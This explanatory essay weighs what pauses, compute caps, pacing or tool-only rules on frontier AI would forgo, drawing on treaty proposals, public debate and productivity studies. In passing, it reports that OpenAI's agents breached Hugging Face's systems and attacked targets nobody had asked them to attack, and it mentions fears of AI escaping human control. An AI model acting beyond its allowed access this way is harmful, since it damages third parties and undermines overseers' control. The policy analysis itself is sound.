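# What AI's economic and scientific gains show about the cost of restraint

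## What would a pause or a cap on AI give up?

The cost of restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is the benefit people forgo when governments or companies limit the development of more capable models. These limits may be binding or voluntary, and they may halt training, legally cap the computing power used for a model, or only slow development. Advocates of restraint worry mainly about what more capable models could do, from carrying out large-scale cyberattacks to escaping human control. The cost of restraint is a separate question, which depends on what AI would otherwise have delivered and how much of that people could still get from existing models.

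### Frontier models and computing power

Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These include the best models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, which uses billions or trillions of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer, rather than an engineer, sets these weights during training. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its mistakes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those mistakes.

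The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in training an AI model. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then build a product around it, often with "scaffolding", extra software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks.

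Researchers usually measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. More FLOP allow a larger network, more training examples or both, and a larger network trained on more examples can learn rarer and subtler patterns. The gains follow regular trends that researchers call "scaling laws". A tenfold increase in training computation tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

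Scaling laws are observed regularities and could break down. They also predict technical scores, which may not matter to customers. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Computation is also only one source of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the FLOP used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, while better algorithms improved efficiency a further two- to sixfold a year. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that limits only the size of training runs would therefore still allow AI to improve in several other ways.

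### Four forms of restraint

A **pause** halts the training of models more capable than those that exist, for a set time or until developers meet some condition. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes the simplest version, in which companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but users would keep every model they have. Engineers could still make those models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data to use after the pause. The group lists both as pitfalls because they allow some progress to continue, but that progress also reduces what a pause would give up. A pause can also be brief and voluntary. OpenAI halted its own model training in 2026 after its AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company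 that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A **compute cap** is a legal ceiling on the FLOP that may go into a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft treaty of this kind, with the United States and China at its head. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people at every mental task until that can be done safely, and it has these thresholds:

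| Training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval, under monitoring, and with methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lowest threshold in a week and the ceiling in about two years. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, 100 times the ceiling. At fivefold growth a year, the ceiling would limit new training to the scale of the largest runs about three years earlier.

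Scher and colleagues would let people go on running existing models, including the 50 to 100 they count as having already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Prompting, which changes a model's instructions but not its weights, would remain unrestricted. They also want to encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ceiling. But these exceptions would be discretionary, and the United States and China could each veto one, so a medical model that needed a very large training run would have no guarantee of approval.

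The treaty would limit more than computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Better chips make existing models cheaper to run, so banning research into them would slow the fall in the price of AI that everyone may still use. A simple pause on training would not have this effect. The drafters concede that their plan forgoes beneficial capabilities, and they expect it might have to last for decades.

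Other caps are looser. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes plans that would move training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP into a single international laboratory, and another plan with a threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A joint laboratory would still produce some frontier models, and the loss would depend on how widely it shared them.

**Pacing** means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, set out the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps: giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, coordinating companies and governments in democratic countries,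 and then seeking agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. Anthropic has since adopted a short waiting period and a training delay.

How much we would give up by slowing AI depends on the method. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote, say, 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. An alternative is to let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier help with AI research. That limit would have little effect unless AI can speed up its own development, in which case the effect would be large.

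The fourth form is a rule that allows only **"tool" AI**, meaning systems that assist people and stay under their control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow systems to have any two of three properties, but not all three: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The rule would permit a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, a very capable general model that acts only when asked, and an independent assistant of modest ability. It would stop systems that could take over a skilled person's whole job. Aguirre proposes to enforce it with hard caps on computation and heavy legal liability for developers who combine all three properties. The caps would apply to running models as well as training them, so this rule could restrict the use of AI in a way that a pause on training does not.

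### The forgone benefit

The benefit forgone under a pause or a cap is the difference, added up over time, between what AI would deliver without restraint and what it would deliver with it. Suppose AI has so far raised a country's output by 4 per cent. Existing models keep running under a pause, so the country keeps that 4 per cent either way. AI's record to date helps to show what better models might bring, but treating past gains as a measure of the forgone benefit could overstate or understate it. The forgone benefit would be small if most of the remaining gains came from spreading current models more widely, and larger than everything AI has done so far if the next models were far more useful than the last.

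In a hypothetical economy that produces $10 trillion a year, AI adds 1.0 percentage point to annual growth without a pause and 0.6 points with one. The 0.6 points come from firms that are still learning to use models they can already buy. A two-year pause would lower growth by 0.4 points a year, so by the end of it output would be about 0.8 per cent, or about $80 billion a year, lower than it would have been.

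Later growth matters more than the initial 0.8 per cent loss. If AI adds 1.4 points to growth in each of the next two years, the loss is only a delay, and the two paths meet by the end of the fourth year. If growth returns to its old rate but never exceeds it, the gap in the level of output lasts. If AI still adds only 0.6 points a year, the gap keeps widening. The table adds up the points and ignores compounding.

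| Shape of the loss | Shortfall after 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total over 10 years, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay later made up | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Lasting gap in level | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Lower growth rate | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 22% |

The loss over a decade from the same two-year pause is nearly fourteen times as large in the last row as in the first. If AI's contribution recovered to 0.9 points rather than 1.0 and stayed there, the shortfall after ten years would be 1.6 per cent, twice the lasting gap.

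Which shape is most likely depends on what happens during the pause. If chips pile up and researchers keep finding better methods, developers can train a much stronger model as soon as the limit lifts, and some catching up is plausible. The draft treaty would prevent much of that catching up because it stops the research too, and for anyone living under it, a limit that lasts for decades is much like a lower growth rate. Pacing that delays every later model by a year or two, with no catching up, produces the lasting gap. The size of that gap depends on how fast output would grow without restraint. If new models had been adding 4 points a year instead of 0.4, the two-year pause would have reduced output by 8 per cent.

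In medicine, catching up also doesn't undo all the harm of a delay. If a drug arrives two years late, the health system may end up no worse off, but the drug comes too late for the patients who died in those two years.

### Share, adoption and saving

A simple identity helps to show where the two paths part:

**gain in output ≈ share of work affected × adoption × saving per task**

The gain from AI is roughly the product of three factors: the fraction of all work, by cost, that AI can do or help with; adoption, which is the fraction of that work in which people use it; and the average cost saving where they do. If AI can help with 40 per cent of work, people use it for half of that, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 20 per cent, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. This works well for existing work that AI makes cheaper but badly for new things, because a proof or a medicine that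 nobody could have produced before doesn't show up as a saving on an old task.

A pause holds the first and third factors near their present values, though they can still rise slowly as better prompts and scaffolding get more out of existing models. Adoption can keep rising, and it often has a long way to go. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, but medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and doctor training. A two-year pause could begin and end before such a system reached most hospitals.

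Over the next four years, adoption in the invented economy rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Under a pause, the gain grows from 4 to 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2). Without one, new models also raise the share of work affected to 50 per cent, and the gain reaches 8 per cent. The pause therefore forgoes 1.6 per cent of output, although AI's total contribution is several times larger. A pause forgoes less when adoption is slow, because fewer people would have used the better models anyway. If adoption had stayed at 50 per cent on both paths, the loss would have been only 1 per cent.

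In practice the factors are not fully separate. A firm may refuse to give a task to a model that fails one time in five but accept a successor that fails one time in a hundred, so a pause can also slow adoption. Pacing slows the growth of the share and the saving. A tool-only rule limits how large the share can get, because people still do the work that needs an independent and highly capable general system, however cheap the tools become.

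The gain from wider adoption is also limited. With the share at 40 per cent and the saving at 20 per cent, full adoption would bring the total gain to 8 per cent, 4 points above the starting level. At 0.6 points a year, the existing models would reach that limit in less than seven years. After that, each further year of pause would forgo the full 1.0 point of growth instead of 0.4.

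## What do opponents and advocates of restraint infer from AI's benefits?

Nearly everyone in this dispute expects AI to bring large benefits. Some of the AI company employees who asked Washington for a way to slow development expect AI to cure diseases, and so do many people who oppose any slowdown. The two sides disagree about how much restraint would reduce those benefits, and about what AI's successes so far imply about the dangers of the next models.

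### The opponents' argument

Opponents of restraint rarely set out their argument in steps, but most versions come down to this:

1. AI's benefits are already large and still growing.
2. Future benefits will resemble past ones or exceed them.
3. Those future benefits depend on continued progress in AI models.
4. A halt would therefore forgo a great deal, and only strong evidence of danger could justify it.

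Londoño (2026) makes almost all of this argument in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause on AI development. Londoño replies that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs, an AI-driven surge in businesses founded by young people, better public services and gains in farming. His examples for the last two are a newspaper column about detecting potholes and an article about smallholders in Kenya. These may be real benefits, but existing models already provide them and would keep running during a pause on training. Londoño's case for the third premise is stronger on computer security, where he thinks defenders need the most capable models to stay ahead of attackers.

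Huddleston (2026), also writing for Cato, argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better ways to address concerns about AI, ones that balance the risks and still let the technology progress. If milder measures would reduce the danger as much as a pause, a pause isn't worth even a small loss. But AI's benefits aren't evidence that the milder measures work. In the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño warns against rigid rules that could smother AI before people fully understand its benefits. Advocates of restraint similarly warn against building powerful systems before people understand the dangers.

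Unleash Prosperity, an American group that the economist Stephen Moore co-founded, makes the economic case in a report called "Boomsday Not Doomsday". According to Fox Business' *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach*, the group expects small improvements to add up as doctors, teachers and builders spend less time on paperwork. Moore goes much further and predicts that AI will halve the cost of building a house. Existing models could provide most of the paperwork savings, but halving the cost of a house would take more, because most of that cost is materials and physical labour, and cutting paperwork does little to reduce it. So most of the gains the group expects would survive a pause, but Moore's prediction probably depends on progress that a pause would stop.

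Koopman and Frazier defend the third premise in *The problem with pausing data centers*, a response to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. They argue that pausing data centres means pausing AI, because AI depends on computing. This is a better argument against the bill than against a pause on training, because companies need data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones. In another article, they apply the second premise to risk, arguing that earlier predictions of catastrophe failed and that safety improved because people deployed AI and learned from it.

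Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, relies more on the claim that the risk is low. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not happened, and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. That harm would come from slower adoption, which a limit on training would not necessarily cause. In September he told CBS News that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can". *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. If that risk were zero, any benefit would outweigh it, so the size of AI's gains would hardly matter.

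Huang's claim of zero is hard to defend, and he has been less absolute elsewhere. A few weeks earlier he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in the CBS interview he said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports. Nvidia would also lose sales if its customers slowed down. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are self-interested too, because their warnings could lead to rules that entrench their market position.

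Some opponents of restraint don't rely on AI's benefits at all. *Press Play To Continue*, an essay addressed to people who care most about safety, argues that campaigns for a pause will probably fail and make AI politics worse.

### Electricity in 1880

A bolder version of the argument relies on AI's future benefits. In simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more. AI would then drive most innovation and most improvement in living standards, so stopping it would nearly stop technological progress. On this view, pausing AI now is like pausing electricity in 1880, before most other technologies came to need it.

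Comparing an AI pause to a halt on electricity in 1880 shows that early uses can be a poor guide to what a general technology will be worth. But the comparison may overstate the harm of a pause, because electricity had hardly any users in 1880. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York only in 1882, so a halt would have left almost nothing to spread. By contrast, more than half of American adults had used generative AI within three years of its mass-market release. A closer parallel might be a ban in 1900 on building larger generators. It would have done real harm, but factories would still have gained for decades from installing electric motors.

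Whether AI is now nearer to its 1880 or its 1900 depends on how much useful work remains to be done with existing models. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to transform society over decades, distinguishes between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, which all advance at different speeds. If adoption is by far the slowest, the 1900 comparison is better. Some defenders of a slowdown expect growth to accelerate even if models stopped improving in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting existing AI to robots. Opponents reply that a limit on chips would slow robotics too, since developers train robots partly in simulations that need a lot of computation.

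The growth models also describe a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that can replace human labour in general. Present gains support the electricity argument only as evidence that such AI is within reach, and many advocates of restraint fear this same kind of AI.

### The advocates' argument

Advocates start from the same successes:

1. Present benefits come from models that already exist, and many come from narrow models, which developers train for one kind of task.
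2. A pause would keep those models in use, and people would go on finding new uses for them.
3. Society can make up a delay, but it cannot undo a catastrophe.
4. A pause therefore costs little compared with what it might prevent.

Aguirre's proposal for "tool" AI depends most on the first premise, because he thinks such tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. If he is right, even a permanent limit on highly autonomous general systems would sacrifice fairly little of AI's benefit. Scher and colleagues rely more on the second premise, since their draft treaty lets existing models run and encourages research on applications.

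Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the AI Futures Project's position, which depends mainly on the third premise. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The group wants to prevent AI that could threaten human survival until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely, which Lifland expects to take many years. Advocates need the second premise more as the slowdown gets longer, because existing models can't supply new gains forever.

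The third premise is only partly true, because people die when medical advances are delayed, and later growth cannot bring them back. Advocates can fairly claim that people can end a pause if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody alive to reconsider. Opponents doubt that governments would end a pause so readily.

Employees of AI companies asked for something weaker than a pause. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They think AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.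 They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Many of them treat AI's benefits as a reason to have that option. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind expects enormous benefits, "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos", but thinks people can capture them safely only if they first build the tools for pacing. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI cites breakthroughs in mathematics and superhuman software engineering to show how fast AI is moving. Laura Weidinger of Google uses the electricity comparison too, arguing that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it.

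An awkward consequence of this position is that each year of delay could forgo large benefits. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in signing that future AI will be extraordinarily powerful compared with anything that exists today. If so, its benefits may also dwarf those of existing models. Dean Ball, another signatory, responds in a comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and that progress would still be much faster than it is today. People would still lose whatever an even faster path would have brought, though nobody could observe that loss directly.

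### Amodei's middle view

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts much of both arguments. He began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that last point. He still wants to slow down because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and building it carefully takes time.

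Amodei has proposed, among other things, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period would mean giving up a few months of AI's benefits, far less than a pause of several years would.

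Lifland thinks the rule is much too weak. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to ensure that AI far smarter than people pursues the goals its developers intend. Much of the disagreement about the cost of restraint is therefore about how long safety research will take. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, partly avoids that question in *Should we pace AI self improvement* (August 2026). It favours preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

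### What a realised gain is evidence for

Sanders cited a Stanford University experiment, in which researchers used AI to help create new viruses, as one reason for a pause. Londoño cites the same experiment as a reason for rapid AI growth, because the viruses infect bacteria and quickly overcame some that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. They might one day treat infections that drugs can't. Reactions split in a similar way after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang called the model artificial general intelligence (AGI) and promised more chips, while OpenAI's chief scientist called the same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

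Everyone in these cases may be reasoning soundly. A success of this kind supports opponents of restraint because it should raise estimates of what the next model would bring, especially if earlier models had failed at the same task.

A gain from an existing AI model should raise the estimate of the benefits that would survive a pause in developing new models, because people could go on using the existing one. AI's past achievements are evidence of what a pause would forgo only if future models would add benefits that existing ones could not.

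A demonstrated benefit may also raise the estimate of what the next model could do wrong, depending on how closely the useful skill resembles a dangerous one. Finding a flaw in software is nearly the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it, but success at spotting potholes is almost no evidence that the next model could carry out cyberattacks. Huang would resist this inference. In *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025), he argues that AI gets safer as it gets stronger, because developers put some of the added computing power into accuracy. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but less convincing for misuse or for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

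A simple rule brings these estimates together. A pause is worth its cost when:

**fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > forgone benefit**

The rule makes the opponents' phrase "strong evidence of danger" more precise. If a pause means forgoing $60 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the pause has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 6 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold rises in proportion to the forgone benefits, which need not grow with AI's total benefits because most of those might survive the pause.

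Suppose two officials, Mara and Tom, use this rule to judge a two-year pause. At first they agree on every number and narrowly oppose the pause. Then an AI model designs a working treatment for a resistant infection, and both revise their estimates.

| | Both, before | Mara, after | Tom, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further gains over two years without a pause | $100bn | $200bn | $200bn |
| Share of those gains that existing models could deliver | 40% | 50% | 70% |
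| Forgone benefit | $60bn | $100bn | $60bn |
| Fall in the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe | 5 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| Expected harm avoided | $50bn | $60bn | $100bn |
| Verdict on the pause | Narrowly against | Clearly against | In favour |

After seeing the same success, Mara and Tom each raised their estimates of the further gains, the share of those gains that existing models could deliver, and the danger. Mara thinks the treatment mainly shows what better models will do. Tom thinks it shows that hospitals have barely begun to use the models they have, and that a model able to design a treatment may soon be able to help design a pathogen.

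More evidence could bring Mara and Tom closer, though the number of successes alone would do little to settle their disagreement. Mara's view of the gains would be more plausible if treatments improved only when researchers switched to a newer model, and Tom's would be more plausible if treatments kept improving while researchers used the same one. Tests of whether the model could also help someone make a pathogen would help them judge the danger.

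Both sides also need to extrapolate consistently. An opponent of restraint who expects much greater benefits from more capable models has to explain why the dangers won't grow too, and a clean safety record with weaker models is only a partial answer. An advocate who expects a sudden jump in danger should allow for a sudden jump in benefits.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, would accept considerable risk for the sake of the lives that AI could save. There is also a question of fairness, because poor countries might bear more of the loss than rich ones. But much of the dispute turns on matters of fact:

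| Question | Answer that helps opponents | Answer that helps advocates |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the gains to workers, firms and economies? | Large, and rising with each new model | Modest, or slow to follow new models |
| How much would better models raise growth? | A lot, so each year of delay is expensive | A little |
| How much could people still gain from existing models? | Little, or only for a year or two | A great deal, for many years |
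| Do advances in science and medicine need frontier models? | Increasingly | Seldom, because narrow models are enough |
| Do defenders need newer models than attackers have? | Yes | No, or a pause would hold attackers back more |
| Could economies make up a delay? | No, because investment and research would shrink | Mostly, once the limit lifted |
| How long would restraint have to last? | Decades | Months, or a year or two |

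## What gains have been measured in workers, firms and national economies?

AI's measured gains are largest for single tasks, smaller for finished products, and hard to find in wages or national statistics. If most of the gain on tasks is lost before it reaches the wider economy, better models might add little until firms deal with the causes of that loss.

### Single tasks

The first experiments tested early language models. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour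 on average. Inexperienced agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, has since run two trials with experienced developers working on their own projects. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, though the data were consistent with a slowdown of anything from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

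The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents that can carry out a long series of steps on their own. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

METR does not trust these estimates either. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. The developers' reluctance is some evidence of a benefit,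 though people may also like AI because it makes work more pleasant.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

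### From code to released software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before adding them to a product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company roughly hit its target ten months after announcing it.

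AI probably did not cause the whole increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent, of which about 12 points came when a developer started using AI and the rest as they used it more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

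The extra changes seem to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and they did not later reverse a larger share of their changes. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, though automated review replaced much of the lost human review. The steady reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about flaws that take years to cause trouble.

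This company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for a typical firm. Even there, the gain was 44 per cent in newer code repositories but only about 12 per cent in those from before 2022, and most large organisations run on old code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains through to the software that developers release. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. It covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The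 table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues then checked four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply in Apple's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, which may account for much of the value.

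### Why the gains shrink

Writing code is one stage of making software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code and launch the product. Each stage combines human effort with the output of the stage before. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between these two inputs, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and bus drivers.

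If code and human effort matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for one stage:

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Code and effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If AI multiplies the code by 17, output rises by 26 per cent, and adding still more code would barely raise it. When that output passes through a second human stage of the same kind, the final gain is only 10 per cent. After a third, it is less than 5 per cent.

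The equal weights are an assumption, but the formula helps show which improvements would be lost in a pause. A new model that only wrote code faster would add almost nothing. One that could reliably review code, or decide what was worth building, might add a lot, because it would speed up the human stages that limit output. Demirer and colleagues already find signs of this. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside the developer, which help with later stages than autocomplete does, raised them by a further 20 per cent.

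The need for human judgement may also explain why programmers show a different pattern from customer support workers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million code contributions from about 160,000 developers, up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, who are probably better at spotting AI's mistakes.

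### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for AI's effects on workers' pay. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, accounting, teaching and journalism. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

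The study found no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large gains. Workplaces also did not hire or pay differently after encouraging chatbot use. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 98 per cent of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings.

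Work changed in other ways. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried one and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Some users took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also slightly more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people switched to affect average earnings.

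Opponents of restraint can reasonably object that pay is a poor measure of output. Employers may have kept the gains, and 85 per cent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, whose value the study did not measure. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial data only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms that adopted chatbots produced more. The pay records in the March 2026 version of their study end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use.

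### Official productivity figures

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it grew by only 0.3 per cent. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and the first estimate for the previous quarter was 1.4 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

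Growth over a whole year is a better guide. US productivity grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau puts average growth at 2.2 per cent a year over the business cycle that began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Americans used AI more in the latest year than in any earlier one, but productivity grew no faster than that average.

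British figures look stronger. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter, as output grew and hours fell. That release was the first to use a new official method of counting hours. The old method counted more hours and so gave slower growth. Changing how hours are counted can alter measured growth by as much as any plausible effect of AI so far.

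Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on US national productivity. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, uses data mostly up to June. They think the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate generative AI, and they note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Another measure is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A worker who gets a second machine produces more per hour without any new technology, and this measure is meant to remove that effect. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS cites a version from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that also adjusts for firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. This adjusted measure grew by only 0.07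 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. CSIS infers that the apparent boom is not a technology boom.

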